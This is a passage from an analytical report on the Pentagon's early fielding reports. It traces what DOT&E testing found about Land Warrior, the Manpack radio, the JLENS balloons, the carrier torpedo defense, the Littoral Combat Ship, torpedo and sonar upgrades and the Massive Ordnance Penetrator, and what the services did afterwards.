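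McQueary was a little more confident in April 2007. In DOT&E's *Land Warrior System*, the summary letter for the early fielding report, he told Congress that Land Warrior was "on track" to be effective and suitable. He could not give a final verdict because the initial operational test was not complete. He expected the equipment to help the battalion understand what was happening around it and control its troops. Testers had not yet examined survivability thoroughly, but results so far suggested that a soldier was as likely to survive with Land Warrior as without it. McQueary did not mention the radio's short range in the letter, though he may have in the full report.

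Because of known vulnerabilities in Iraq, he asked the Army to have the National Security Agency certify Land Warrior's communications security, and to get the whole system accredited under the Pentagon's security rules, before taking it into combat. He also asked the Army to develop a "quick release" procedure for the battery by then, so that soldiers could get out of the equipment immediately if it caught fire.

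The Army had little time for either. Defense Industry Daily's *Infantry-21*, a trade-press account of the program, dates the battalion's deployment to April 2007, the same month as the letter. A battalion can probably learn a battery drill in a few days, but security accreditation depends on outside officials.

It is unclear whether the Army did what McQueary asked. DOT&E mentioned neither the certification nor the quick release in its next annual entry, *Land Warrior* (fiscal 2007), which covers the deployment. Soldiers in Iraq reported that the battery ran too hot. This does not show that any battery caught fire or that the soldiers lacked a release procedure, but DOT&E was still asking for a better battery.

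McQueary's forecast held up better on effectiveness than on suitability. DOT&E found that Land Warrior improved the battalion's missions in Iraq, especially at night, when troops on foot could move faster and more accurately. Platoon leaders and their superiors had a clearer picture of events. Squad leaders and their soldiers noticed much less benefit, and nobody relied on the system in close combat or after making contact with the enemy. The satellite navigation signal dropped out when soldiers entered buildings, a serious limitation in a war fought largely in towns.

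The radio remained a problem. Squads and platoons did not use it as their main way of talking because its range was short and its sound quality varied. It also could not communicate with the standard FM radios other units carried. Soldiers complained that the equipment was heavy and bulky, often froze, and needed rebooting. Contractors kept it running from a forward base, as the Army had planned, but unit leaders worried that they might not have as much contractor help in the future.

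The 2006 test had already exposed problems with the radio's range and the dependence on contractors. In its fiscal 2007 entry, DOT&E noted that all three of its recommendations from the previous year still stood. They concerned the radio, the balance between contractors and Army mechanics, and which soldiers should get the system's weapon-related equipment.

The Army withdrew future funding for Land Warrior in December 2006, four months before McQueary wrote his letter, so the early fielding report did not end the program. Oddly, the Army still sent a battalion to war with the equipment. McQueary did not give the Army's reasons in the letter. Perhaps the Army used the equipment because it was already available. Soldiers had sent voice and text messages over 350 Land Warrior sets during a communications exercise before the deployment.

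Land Warrior continued after it lost its funding. According to Defense Industry Daily, a Pentagon acquisition report of April 2007 listed the $4 billion program as terminated. In September the Army gave General Dynamics a $34.2 million contract to equip another Stryker brigade. The new version weighed 7.2 pounds, down from about 17 in 2006. Reporters had quoted a sergeant at a training exercise who thought the equipment made a soldier "a slower, heavier target", but by August one defense writer claimed that a slimmed-down version had begun to prove useful in Iraq.

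The order shows that the Army still wanted Land Warrior after some months of combat use. McQueary's broadly favorable letter may have helped, but accounts from the battalion probably mattered more. In its fiscal 2007 entry, DOT&E still discussed improvements to make "if funding is restored" and suggested carrying Land Warrior's requirements into a successor, the Ground Soldier System.

The Army's other early fielding report from 2007, which DOT&E sent to Congress in June, covered the Stryker Mobile Gun System. The report is classified, so outsiders cannot tell what McQueary warned about or whether the Army acted on it before the vehicles went into use.

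### A radio issued after it failed a test

The Manpack is a two-channel radio that soldiers carry on their backs or mount in a vehicle. Its software lets it switch between *waveforms*, ways of encoding and transmitting a signal. The Army's existing SINCGARS radios use an older waveform of the same name. The newer Soldier Radio Waveform, which the Army chose for companies and platoons, can carry voice and data over a network of radios.

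Unlike Land Warrior, the Manpack had been through a large operational test well before the Army issued it, and it had failed. In May 2012 a motorized infantry company used the radio on a range of missions at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, as DOT&E reported that year. The newer waveform worked well, but the older one had poor voice quality and a shorter range than the radios the Manpack was meant to replace, so the office rated the Manpack not effective. It also rated the radio not suitable because it broke down and was unavailable too often. The Army had installed it badly in its mine-resistant trucks, which made its performance worse.

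Chris Marzilli, president of the General Dynamics division that made the Manpack, disputed the result. He said in an October interview, probably in 2012, that the White Sands results were "not representative of the product" and that a later test had shown the problems were solved. Gilmore, by then the Director, inserted rebuttals into a copy of the news story, and congressional staff received it, according to Inside Defense. He pointed out that the Manpack had already shown poor range and reliability, as well as heat problems, in a user test in June 2011. Some people in Congress therefore knew about these faults long before the early fielding report of December 2013.

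Marzilli was right about some of the improvement. The older waveform did better in an engineering test in September 2012, although conditions were benign. But the newer waveform averaged only 177 hours between serious failures, and the Army required 477. At that rate, the radio had a 66 percent chance of getting through a 72-hour mission, against a required 86 percent, according to DOT&E's fiscal 2013 entry on the program, *Handheld, Manpack, and Small Form Fit (HMS) Manpack Radio*.

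Those percentages match a standard formula. If failures occur at random and at a constant average rate, the chance of getting through *t* hours without a failure is e^(−*t*/*M*), where *M* is the average time between failures. With *t* = 72, the formula gives 0.67 for *M* = 177 (the office seems to have rounded down) and 0.86 for *M* = 477. About one radio in three would therefore fail during a three-day mission, while the Army had been prepared to accept about one in seven.

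In July and August 2013 the Army issued Manpacks to the 101st Airborne Division anyway. DOT&E called this a "schedule-driven plan without apparent concern about performance deficiencies". The schedule was probably the one for the Army's "capability sets", packages of network equipment issued to whole units at once. The Department of Defense justified buying another 1,500 Manpacks in December 2013 as support for these sets, while the Army prepared a competition for the full-rate contract.

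That purchase brought the total to 5,326 radios, 7 percent of the number the Army eventually wanted. DOT&E sent Congress its early fielding report the same month, at least three months after the division received the radios. Pentagon documents give two dates for the purchase's approval, December 8 and December 12, and DOT&E's list gives only the month of the report, so it is unclear whether the official who approved the purchase had seen the report.

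The annual entry for fiscal 2013 is the best guide to what Gilmore thought at the time. His first recommendation was that the Army make sure the units that already had the radio understood its limitations. He also wanted the Army to correct the faults found in 2012, run another operational test as soon as possible after enough engineering tests, and write a detailed plan for reaching the required reliability. Explaining the limits was the easiest of these and the most useful to the 101st Airborne, because troops who know that a radio has a short range can bring another radio.

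The Army ran more tests in 2014. DOT&E's fiscal 2014 entry, *Manpack Radio*, gives the results, and the table shows them alongside the earlier ones.

| Test | Conditions | Range and voice | Average time between serious failures (477 hours required) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012, operational | Motorized infantry company, White Sands | Newer waveform good; older one poor | Below the requirement |
| September 2012, engineering | Benign | Older waveform improved | 177 hours for the newer waveform |
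| January–February 2014, engineering | Mostly stationary radios with a clear line of sight, Fort Huachuca, Arizona | Good, except with the older waveform on both channels at once | 217 hours |
| April–May 2014, operational | Infantry and cavalry units, Fort Bliss, Texas | Newer waveform's range too short on foot, adequate from vehicles | More than 477 hours for the newer waveform; older one below its requirement |

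In 2012 the older waveform had been the main problem and the newer one had looked good, but in the 2014 operational test the newer waveform did not reach far enough for companies and platoons on foot. Gilmore did not find this surprising, since the newer waveform uses a much higher frequency than SINCGARS, and higher frequencies have shorter ranges and are more affected by hills and other obstacles. Vehicles have higher antennas, and the mounted unit also had more radios close together to pass messages along. He therefore rated the Manpack effective in vehicles but not on foot.

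The Manpack radio was still not suitable, mainly because of its weight, which better software could do little about. With the batteries and antennas for a 24-hour operation, it weighed 35 pounds, compared with 12 for the old SINCGARS radio. It also got hot enough to bother the soldiers carrying it, although it technically met the military standard.

The reliability results are harder to interpret. The newer waveform met its requirement in the difficult test at Fort Bliss, only months after the radio had averaged 217 hours in the easier test at Fort Huachuca. DOT&E did not explain the difference. The Army may have fixed something between the tests, the two tests may have counted failures differently, or the difference may be due to chance. The older waveform again missed its reliability target, but the unit still carried out its mission.

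Gilmore wrote that the Army had addressed his recommendations from the previous year. He did not describe how it had informed the 101st Airborne, so it is unclear what the soldiers were told. Responding to the 2014 findings in Defense News' *DOT&E Army networking gear needs upgrades* (2015), the Army said it was working on some of the problems, but it called the Manpack a "critical capability" and stressed that soldiers valued having two channels in one radio. This is a reasonable defense of a two-channel radio, but it does not address the problem of platoons being out of range.

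The Manpack never reached a full-rate decision on the basis of these tests. The Army opened the next phase to all manufacturers, and the winning radios had to go through their own initial operational test. DOT&E reported on that test in July 2021, eight years after the 101st Airborne received its Manpacks. These were probably different models, but some of the complaints were similar. DOT&E found the new Manpack hard to carry because of its weight, size and heat, and advised the Army to design a network that prioritized range for voice and position reports. The test had not produced enough data to judge reliability. A year later, DOT&E said that it still lacked enough data and that the Army had not corrected the radio's cybersecurity faults.

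### A radar balloon near Washington

JLENS carried radars on a pair of tethered balloons, each 74 meters long, which could float as high as 10,000 feet. From that height a radar can detect cruise missiles, drones and other low-flying aircraft that are below a ground radar's horizon. One balloon's radar searched a wide area, while the other's tracked particular targets precisely enough for fighters or missile batteries to shoot at them.

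JLENS went into early use without an urgent request from a war zone. Army leaders had tried to cancel it in 2010, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a $2.7 billion air-defense system became a 'zombie' program*. General Peter Chiarelli, then the Army's vice chief of staff, wanted to spend the money on protection against the rockets, artillery and mortars that were killing soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan. Raytheon, the main contractor, lobbied to save the program, and General James Cartwright, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued for a trial near Washington. Congress approved money for the trial in 2011.

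The Pentagon then dropped all production of JLENS but kept the two sets it had. The Department of Defense reported that in January 2013 the council of senior officers that reviews military requirements agreed to put one set at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland for an "operational exercise" of about three years. The exercise would let the commander responsible for defending North America judge JLENS in use, to "inform a future decision for enduring operational employment", according to a U.S. Army budget document. JLENS went into use early to show whether it was worth having, which is a better reason than a fixed schedule, provided that nobody relies on the equipment in the meantime.

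Soldiers had tried JLENS in two early user tests in Utah in fiscal 2013, with a lot of help from contractors. DOT&E's *JLENS*, the program's entry for that year, lists the tests' limitations. Safety and aviation rules limited how targets could fly. The program office could not get a simulator for more demanding attacks to work, so the second test did not include them. All the testing took place far inland, though the balloons were going to a site near the coast.

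The tracking radar consistently produced data good enough to guide air defense missiles. JLENS had also supported four live missile tests, and in one of them an Army missile destroyed a target drone. The tests were controlled demonstrations that used equipment JLENS does not normally include, and Gilmore credited the system with only "a potential capability" in this role.

Reliability was the main weakness. A year earlier, the Los Angeles Times reported, the office had found that JLENS stayed up and working for an average of 21 hours per launch, although it was designed for 30 days of continuous surveillance. It had improved by 2013, but it still missed its requirements for how often it was available, how quickly crews could repair it and how long it ran before a failure ended the mission. It also had trouble telling friendly aircraft from others and continuously tracking targets. Security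 testing was limited to a basic check for vulnerabilities because JLENS was not ready for a team of mock attackers. Gilmore repeated an earlier request for a plan to improve reliability and asked the Army to make sure soldiers were properly trained for the exercise.

### Why Congress did not get the JLENS report

DOT&E completed an early fielding report on JLENS in February 2014, but no public copy has turned up. DOT&E listed the report as "not sent to Congress", along with an October 2013 "quick look" assessment of JLENS, and gave no reason.

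The most likely explanation is that JLENS was no longer headed for production. The office had already concluded that, for this reason, the program would not need an initial operational test. A lawyer could fairly argue that no report was required either, because the report is meant to come before a full-rate production decision and none was ahead. The office may also have thought that an exercise did not count as operational use.

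The argument from the word "exercise" is the weaker of the two, because the U.S. Army linked the trial to Operation Noble Eagle, the standing mission to guard American airspace, and Raytheon announced in December 2014 that JLENS was in place to help defend Washington. Still, the statute is vague enough that the missing report is poor evidence of a violation. Nor was the office hiding bad news, since it had published the main criticisms in its annual report.

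However, the public lost DOT&E's annual updates on JLENS for the next two years. DOT&E's *FY14 Table of Contents* and *FY15 Table of Contents* list no chapter on the program, even though the exercise was then under way. When the Los Angeles Times investigated JLENS in September 2015, it called the 2013 entry the test office's "most recent assessment". Its reporters apparently did not know that the office had since written an early fielding report.

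### The exercise and the breakaway

The first balloon went up in December 2014. Software problems kept the second balloon, which carried the tracking radar, on the ground for most of 2015. On April 15, Douglas Hughes, a postal worker, flew a gyrocopter through 30 miles of restricted airspace and landed on the lawn of the U.S. Capitol. JLENS was meant to detect low, slow aircraft like this one, but the head of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) told Congress that the system was "not operational" that day. In late July, it still had no connection to NORAD's air defense network. The second balloon made two flights of about an hour each in August.

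NORAD took operational control of JLENS on October 15, 2015. Thirteen days later, the balloon with the tracking radar broke loose.

The Los Angeles Times' *Missing batteries among issues that caused Army’s runaway blimp in 2015* (2016) reconstructed the accident from accounts by people familiar with the investigation and a briefing for congressional staff. A tube that measured air pressure inside the balloon malfunctioned, and the ground crew did not notice or did not deal with it, so the fans that should have kept the balloon firm did not switch on. The balloon lost pressure and swung sideways to the wind, and gusts of up to 69 miles an hour bent its tail fins. It became unstable and pulled on the tether until the tether tore. A separate device should have deflated the balloon and brought it down within two miles, but nobody had installed the backup batteries. The balloon drifted for hours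 into Pennsylvania, where the trailing tether damaged power lines and cut off electricity to 35,000 people.

DOT&E's public findings criticized the reliability of JLENS, but they don't show that the office predicted this accident. In the 2013 entry, Gilmore listed the fully extended tether among the system's successful demonstrations. He warned that bad weather could weaken the radar or force crews to bring the balloons down, which is different from a balloon breaking away. His advice on training was the most relevant to the accident, because the military blamed human error and procedures as well as design, and afterwards promised better training and more staff. But officials would not say who had left out the batteries, and both soldiers and contractors managed the balloons. A clearer warning came in 2010, when a storm tore a civilian balloon from its mooring at a test site in North Carolina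 and it destroyed a JLENS balloon on the ground.

The office's next public criticisms, published in C4ISRNET's *More bad news for JLENS* in January 2016, were again about the radar. The office reported that the search radar's software, meant to cope with crowded skies, excluded some kinds of target altogether, so JLENS might not track some high-priority ones. Electronic interference restricted the frequencies the radar could use, and NORAD was not getting clear tracks in time. These problems would have mattered even if the tether had held, because the East Coast has some of the busiest airspace in the country and the earlier tests had taken place in remote areas.

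Secretary of Defense Ash Carter wanted to resume the exercise, and military officials told congressional staff that they needed another $27 million. The exercise was supposed to determine whether JLENS would stay in Maryland permanently and whether the Army would buy more, according to DSIAC's *NORAD/NORTHCOM Says JLENS Program Will Fly Again* (2016). Congress had already cut the program's fiscal 2016 funding because of the accident, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. In March 2016, Congress refused to let the Army move money from elsewhere to make up the difference. According to the Army's budget papers, a July 2017 memo called for a plan to terminate JLENS, with disposal of the equipment in fiscal 2018 and 2019.

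## What did the reports find about ships, torpedoes and bombs, and what happened next?

### A torpedo defense for aircraft carriers

Between 2014 and 2017 the Navy sent five aircraft carriers to sea with an unfinished defense against torpedoes. In 2018 it stopped the work and planned to remove the equipment. DOT&E's first early fielding report on the system, from April 2014, is classified. But the office published a few pages on the program in every annual report from fiscal 2013 to fiscal 2018, so outsiders can follow this case more closely than most.

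The Navy's Surface Ship Torpedo Defense (SSTD) project combined a detector, the Torpedo Warning System (TWS), with an interceptor, the Countermeasure Anti-Torpedo (CAT), which is itself a small torpedo. DOT&E's *SSTD*, the program's entry for fiscal 2013, explains the design. The carrier tows an array, a cable with underwater microphones. A computer combines the sounds with data from the ship's radar and tracks each contact. When a contact looks like a torpedo, consoles on the bridge and in the combat center alert the crew and calculate settings for the interceptor. An operator then gives the order to fire. The interceptor, less than seven inches across, has to find the torpedo with its own sonar and explode near enough to destroy it.

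The Navy wanted the array to use both passive sonar, which only listens, and active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and picks up the echoes. Active sonar matters most against quiet torpedoes, which make little sound for passive sonar to detect.

The Navy had been working on an interceptor of this kind for more than ten years. It sped up the work after the South Korean warship Cheonan sank in March 2010, in an explosion that investigators blamed on a North Korean torpedo, and after the Navy's own Fifth Fleet, which operates in the Middle East, made an urgent request. The Navy had originally planned to protect destroyers but decided to protect carriers and supply ships instead.

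The system's detector belonged to one of the Pentagon's smaller classes of program, and its interceptor was not yet an acquisition program, so neither was a major program. Congress may therefore have received this report because the Director can add smaller programs to the oversight list.

### What the Navy had tried before the first carrier sailed

The Navy put a prototype detector on the USS George H. W. Bush in March 2013 and tested it off Virginia five times that year. The detector ran for about 142 hours in all and had 16 chances to spot an exercise torpedo heading for the ship.

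Engineers tested the interceptor mostly on ranges in Washington State and British Columbia. They ran 27 scripted trials of whether it could detect, track and intercept a target. Only five used the chemical-fuel motor that the interceptor would have in combat. The others used a reusable electric motor or the back end of a larger torpedo, because the combat motor is expensive and hard to reuse. The motor determines how fast and how far the interceptor can go, so most of the trials were weak evidence of whether it could reach a torpedo in time.

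In November 2013 the Navy held a "quick reaction assessment", a short operational test to help decide whether to field a system quickly. The crew of the Bush, with help from contractors, fired five interceptors, two of them with the combat motor, at exercise torpedoes. DOT&E found that an interceptor could detect and home on some of the targets if the crew aimed it properly.

This evidence had a large gap because the Navy, for safety, ran both the targets and the interceptors deeper than they would run in a real attack. Most torpedoes that threaten ships travel nearer the surface, where an interceptor has more trouble tracking them, and nobody had tested this before the assessment. The engineers had also focused their earlier tests on predicting how the interceptor would perform in the scenarios planned for November, so the results partly reflect preparation for those scenarios.

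### The report arrives after the ship has left

DOT&E had planned to send its early fielding report between January and March 2014, but sent it in April, after the Bush had left for the Middle East in February. In its fiscal 2014 entry, *SSTD TWS & CAT*, DOT&E summarized its finding that the system had shown some ability to detect certain types of torpedo. It added that the Navy had done most of the testing in waters with easy acoustic conditions, which may have inflated the results.

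In March, after the ship left but before the report came out, the Navy had discovered a fault in the device that keeps the interceptor's warhead safe before launch and arms it afterwards. The fault would have made the interceptor much less effective. DOT&E sent a classified update in August, after a briefing from the Navy. The Navy developed a fix but did not install it in the interceptors on the Bush, because of safety concerns and the ship's schedule. For about eight months, until it came home in November, the carrier had interceptors on board that the Navy knew were faulty.

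An earlier report would not have caught this fault, because the Navy found it only after the ship had sailed. The August update was probably more useful than the original, because its readers learned about a specific defect while the ship was still deployed, and the officers in command could plan around it.

The Navy fitted the next carrier, the USS Theodore Roosevelt, with a temporary version of the system. A second assessment in November 2014 went badly, partly because of the weather. The Navy completed two of the four events it had planned, and one of five in a contractor test held at the same time. DOT&E advised the Navy to fix the problems with the active sonar and other parts, and retest them, before the ship sailed. The Roosevelt left in March 2015 without the active sonar, which was not ready.

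DOT&E sent its second early fielding report that same month, and the public summary was much harsher. According to DOT&E's fiscal 2015 entry, *SSTD TWS and CAT*, the equipment on the two carriers had "not demonstrated an effective capability" against realistic torpedo attacks. Fourteen of the report's recommendations were still outstanding at the end of that fiscal year. The report is presumably one of the five in DOT&E's annual total for fiscal 2015.

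### False alarms, reliability and lethality

A carrier sails among merchant ships, fishing boats and its own escorts, all of which make noise. A crew that gets many false alarms will waste interceptors or start to ignore the alerts. DOT&E wrote repeatedly that it could not tell how serious this problem was. The test areas had fewer sources of false alarms than the waters where the carriers would operate, and the scripted events let operators concentrate on finding a torpedo. In an October 2017 test, the detector raised no false alarms, but hardly any other ships were in the area.

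The automatic detector also relied heavily on people. For the November 2013 assessment, the Navy added civilian acoustics specialists to watch the displays, and detection improved. By fiscal 2015, DOT&E thought these contractors accounted for most of the system's ability to detect torpedoes and alert the crew. They sailed with the carriers to operate the equipment and train sailors, much as contractors had kept Land Warrior running in Iraq.

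The active sonar was the least reliable part for years. It failed during the November 2014 assessment, in some new ways and in some of the ways an older model had. In a test the following summer, half of its transducers, the parts that make the sound, shorted out on the third day. The contractors eventually made it more reliable. In trials between October 2016 and May 2017, it sent out more than 36,000 pulses and only two amplifiers failed. In October 2017 it ran for over 45 hours without a fault. By then the interceptors and their launchers were the bigger worry, because some of them failed before launch.

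The evidence on the warhead's lethality was better than the evidence on the whole interceptor's. The Navy had tested an earlier version of the warhead on representative torpedoes in 2002 and 2008. DOT&E concluded that it should destroy some types if the interceptor passed close enough and the fuze went off at the right moment. In an August 2015 test on land, the warhead armed and exploded. None of these tests showed that an interceptor could get close enough to a real torpedo at a realistic depth, and in 2018 DOT&E still described the interceptor's lethality as "untested".

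The test targets were older American torpedoes and training targets, which the Navy had not accredited as a match for any real enemy weapon. In its fiscal 2016 entry, *SSTD TWS and CAT*, DOT&E suspected that the targets were louder than most threats in some circumstances, which would make them easier to detect. A year later it thought they might be louder or quieter than real threats, because nobody had measured their noise at the right depth.

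### Five carriers, then none

These are the carriers that deployed with the system.

| Carrier | Deployment | Version |
|---|---|---|
| George H. W. Bush | February to November 2014; another ended in fiscal 2017 | Permanent |
| Theodore Roosevelt | March to November 2015 | Temporary |
| Harry S. Truman | Left in late 2015 | Permanent |
| Dwight D. Eisenhower | Left in spring 2016 | Temporary |
| Nimitz | Left in fiscal 2017 | Permanent |

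The count matches a report in Defense Daily, a trade publication, of three permanent installations by 2018 and two earlier temporary ones. Even the permanent version was incomplete. The design called for four launch cradles with six interceptors each, but the Truman had only two cradles. All five carriers deployed with only passive sonar.

The Navy had hoped that deployments would both protect the ships and produce data for the engineers. The deployments helped identify some causes of false alarms. But the crews of the Roosevelt and the Truman rarely put the array in the water, where it has to be to detect torpedoes. DOT&E attributed this to operational limits and to the way carriers operate when deployed, but gave no details.

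Early fielding also took equipment and people away from development. The same Navy staff and contractors had to build the sets, install them, support them at sea and finish the design. Prototypes of the detector kept leaving with deploying carriers, so the company working on it had no complete system to test. In fiscal 2015 the Navy postponed the date for a usable capability from 2018 to 2022, and DOT&E blamed early fielding for a delay of three to four years.

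The size of that estimate is open to question, because weapons programs often run late for other reasons and the active sonar had been in trouble since at least 2011. But staff and prototypes were diverted. In July 2016 the Navy tested the system on a supply ship, using parts taken off carriers after their deployments, and collected a large amount of data. The engineers seem to have learned more from the parts in that one test than from deploying them on the carriers.

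There was still a reasonable case for sending the first set to sea. The Navy's other defenses included towed decoys and noisemakers, which are meant to lure a torpedo away but don't destroy it. A poor interceptor might be better than none against an urgent threat. The case for equipping the fourth and fifth carriers is much weaker, because by then the Navy knew that crews rarely used the array and that the work was slowing development.

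In the summer of 2016 the Navy cut the system's funding from fiscal 2018 onward. It would pay to maintain the permanent installations but not to finish developing them. DOT&E objected in its fiscal 2017 entry, *SSTD TWS CAT*, writing that the Navy should also pay to complete the system if it meant to keep deploying it. DOT&E also asked the Navy to order crews to use the array while under way, so that the deployments would at least produce data. It repeated its request for a master plan for testing, which it had made in every entry since fiscal 2013. The Navy had stopped work on the basis for that plan in May 2017.

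The October 2017 test was the last DOT&E reported. The Navy completed three events in its own assessment, two of them with a pair of torpedoes launched almost together. DOT&E sent a classified update in April 2018, which shows that the office was still using the early fielding label that year. After more than four years of deployments, DOT&E did not have enough data to judge whether the system was effective or suitable.

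The Navy suspended the effort in September 2018, according to DOT&E's fiscal 2018 entry, *Surface Ship Torpedo Defense (SSTD) System*. The Navy planned to return all carriers to their normal state during maintenance periods between fiscal 2019 and 2023. DOT&E dropped the system from its oversight list and made no further recommendations.

The office did not give the Navy's reason. The press assumed poor performance, as in The War Zone's *The Navy Is Ripping Out Underperforming Anti-Torpedo Torpedoes From Its Supercarriers*. That is plausible, but the decision to cut development money came two years earlier, and later tests showed some improvement. The Navy may simply not have wanted to pay for the remaining work.

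In July and August 2019, the crew of the Eisenhower was still training on the anti-torpedo system for a mandatory inspection, according to The War Zone's *Sailors On U.S. Navy Carriers Are Still Training To Use Unreliable Anti-Torpedo* (2019). Crews had to stay qualified to use the equipment as long as it remained on board.

### A new warship goes to Singapore

The Littoral Combat Ship is a small warship that the Navy designed to switch between missions. The basic ship, which the Navy calls the seaframe, carries one of three "mission packages" of equipment, for fighting other surface vessels, clearing mines or hunting submarines. The two seaframe designs, Freedom and Independence, are each named after their first ship. The Navy wanted very small crews to keep running costs down.

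The Navy sent the USS Freedom to Singapore for ten months in 2013, equipped with the package for fighting surface vessels. The deployment was partly an experiment. According to GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2014), the Navy wanted to "prove its concept", demonstrate what the ship could do and collect data. These are respectable reasons to send an untested ship abroad in peacetime, especially to a friendly port with repair facilities.

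The Navy completed another quick reaction assessment of the Freedom in December 2012, and this was the best test evidence before the voyage. DOT&E wrote in its annual entry for fiscal 2013 that the assessment had revealed faults in performance, reliability and operator training. The Navy had not yet done a comprehensive operational test of the ship.

That entry is also the best public guide to what DOT&E thought when it sent its early fielding report on the seaframes and mission packages in December 2013. Problems with the 57 mm gun had kept the Freedom from showing that it could meet the Navy's surface warfare requirements, according to *Top Weapons Tester Finds More Navy LCS Problems* (2014), a Military.com story about the annual report. The surface warfare package did improve the ship's ability to defend itself against surface vessels and to stop and search others, but nobody had tested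 it on the Independence design.

The report came too late to help anyone manage the deployment. It came out in the same month that the Freedom left the western Pacific, on December 10, according to Stars and Stripes' *Littoral combat ship's maiden deployment marked by highs, lows* (2013). The assessment's results had been available for about a year by then, but Congress had some earlier warning from DOT&E's 2010 report on the ship.

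During the voyage, the crew delivered relief supplies in the Philippines after Typhoon Haiyan in November 2013, but maintenance problems kept the ship in port three times. It had trouble with its diesel generators, air compressors and some cables. GAO's *The Future of the Navy's Littoral Combat Ship* (2014) concluded that parts of the Navy's plan for operating the ships could work, but that the Navy had not dealt with the remaining risks in crew workload, training and maintenance.

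This was useful to learn, and a short test might not have shown it. A small crew can probably cope with almost anything for a week, but it takes months at sea to find out whether they can keep up with repairs and still get enough sleep. But delivering relief supplies is not evidence that a ship can fight, and the deployment could not resolve the questions about the gun.

The Navy responded publicly in January 2014, to the annual report rather than the early fielding report. By then it had already made a number of fixes, according to the Military.com story. Pointing to those fixes was a fair reply to criticism of faulty generators and cables, which engineers can repair or replace. DOT&E later went beyond individual parts and criticized what the Navy wanted the ship to do.

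In 2014 the Navy ran an operational test on the USS Fort Worth, a newer ship of the Freedom design, and DOT&E reported shortcomings in air defense and reliability. In August 2013 DOT&E had approved a revised master plan for testing the ship, but it rejected a version in fiscal 2014.

The Secretary of Defense asked DOT&E for an independent view of the Navy's ideas for a successor. In October 2014, the office concluded that matching the survivability and range of abilities of a modern frigate would require either major modifications to the existing design or a new ship.

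While working on the fiscal 2014 defense act, lawmakers also told the Navy to report on the ship in coordination with DOT&E, and they extended the requirement the next year. DOT&E's *Unclassified Report on the Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* is the redacted public version of what the office contributed. Its main conclusion, as DOT&E restated it in a later annual entry, was that stationing the ship in forward areas where it might meet intense combat, as the Navy now planned, appeared "inconsistent with its inherent survivability". The Navy had also not yet shown that the packages for countering mines and submarines worked.

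A ship that cannot survive where the Navy intends to use it is a much more serious problem than a generator failure in Singapore that causes a delay. A successful relief mission or a list of repairs is little evidence of whether a ship can survive there.

### Upgrades to torpedoes and sonar

The Navy often fields a new version of something the fleet already uses, and the Mk 48 torpedo is the best example. It is the only weapon American submarines use against ships and other submarines, Defense Daily reported. DOT&E wrote an early fielding report in fiscal 2007 on the version with a new sonar, the Common Broadband Advanced Sonar System (CBASS), and another in fiscal 2011 on a software upgrade. In May 2019 the Navy fielded another upgrade to the CBASS torpedo, Advanced Processor Build 5, before finishing the initial operational test.

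The 2007 report is classified, so outsiders cannot compare its warnings with how the torpedo later performed. Testing continued for years, and in fiscal 2014, seven years after that report, DOT&E approved an addition to the test plan for the CBASS version and an older one. It is unclear whether Congress received an early fielding report on the 2019 upgrade.

Three early fieldings in about 12 years look more like routine than a series of emergencies. A decent argument for fielding a torpedo upgrade early is that if engineering tests suggest it is better than the working version it replaces, waiting leaves submarines with the worse torpedo. The risk is that the new version performs better in most conditions but worse in a few. A submarine captain who doesn't know which conditions those are has no other kind of torpedo to fall back on, although the Navy can reduce the risk by keeping some of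 the older versions on board.

DOT&E also sent an early fielding report on new software for the lighter Mk 54 torpedo in fiscal 2012 and a report on follow-on testing in September 2014.

The Navy also deploys surface ships with sonar upgrades before operational testing is finished. In December 2014 DOT&E sent a classified early fielding report on an upgrade to the AN/SQQ-89, the main system these ships use to find and attack submarines. Ships had deployed with the upgrade before its initial operational test, which began in fiscal 2014. Two years later, DOT&E still did not expect the test to finish until fiscal 2017.

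The office published a one-sentence finding that the system had shown some ability to detect submarines and incoming American torpedoes in deep water. The finding does not cover shallow water, where echoes from the bottom make sonar harder to use, or the torpedoes an enemy would fire. A commander could still use it as a practical guide, for example by trusting the system less close to shore.

DOT&E also sent Congress a report in February 2014 on SURTASS, a sonar towed by surveillance ships, and its compact low-frequency sound source. Low-frequency sound travels a long way under water, so a ship can use it to search for quiet submarines at a distance. The office's list gives the report's name and month but not its findings. DOT&E approved an operational test plan for the same equipment in the same fiscal year, so a fuller test was planned.

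### A bomb for buried targets

The Massive Ordnance Penetrator is a bomb of about 30,000 pounds that the B-2 drops on tunnels and bunkers ordinary bombs cannot reach. Its heavy steel case carries it deep into rock or concrete before it explodes. DOT&E's early fielding report of October 2013 was its third on the bomb, probably because the Air Force kept changing the weapon. DOT&E listed the report by title and month, without a summary.

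American B-2s first used the bomb in combat in June 2025, when they dropped 14 on buried nuclear sites in Iran. The raid provided some important evidence about the weapon, but it was not an operational test that could settle whether the weapon works. It was more realistic than any test range in that crews flew a very long mission and released the bombs over a defended country, with ordinary military planning and no engineers standing by.

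But a raid is a poor way to measure what the bomb does underground. On a range, testers know how thick the concrete is and how hard the rock is. They can put instruments in the target and later dig up the bomb to see how far it went and whether the fuze worked. They can also repeat the drop at another angle or against different rock. An attacker has to estimate the target's construction beforehand and judge the damage mostly from outside, where the entry hole doesn't show how deep the bomb went or what it destroyed.

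Even a destroyed target would not prove that the bomb performed as designed. If several bombs strike the same point, each can deepen the hole for the next, so together they may destroy the site even if no single bomb reaches the depth its designers promised. A target could also survive a bomb that worked as designed if the tunnel was deeper than planners thought.

Reliability is easier to put in numbers. Suppose that all 14 bombs worked perfectly and that failures are independent. If each bomb had a chance *p* of failing, the chance of 14 successes in a row would be (1 − *p*)^14. With *p* = 0.19 this is about 0.05, so even a bomb that fails almost one time in five would have a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect raid. Fourteen successes would therefore largely rule out a very unreliable weapon, but they would not distinguish a failure rate of 2 percent from one of 10 percent, a difference that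 matters when planners decide how many bombs to send.

The raid is also weak evidence on whether DOT&E was right in 2013, because the Air Force had almost 12 years after the October report to modify the bomb. If the B-2s carried a different version to Iran, Congress could learn little from its success or failure about the version the Director assessed.

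## Did the reports change what was fielded?

There is no public case in which the military called off a deployment because of an early fielding report. Some units probably got useful warnings, and some programs fixed faults the Director had described, but it is hard to tell how much of this would have happened without the reports.

### What would count as influence

The clearest sign that a report had influence would be a service canceling or narrowing a deployment, for example by sending fewer units or forbidding troops to rely on a weapon for a certain task. Such a decision would leave evidence, such as an order, a changed schedule or a ship that sailed without the equipment.

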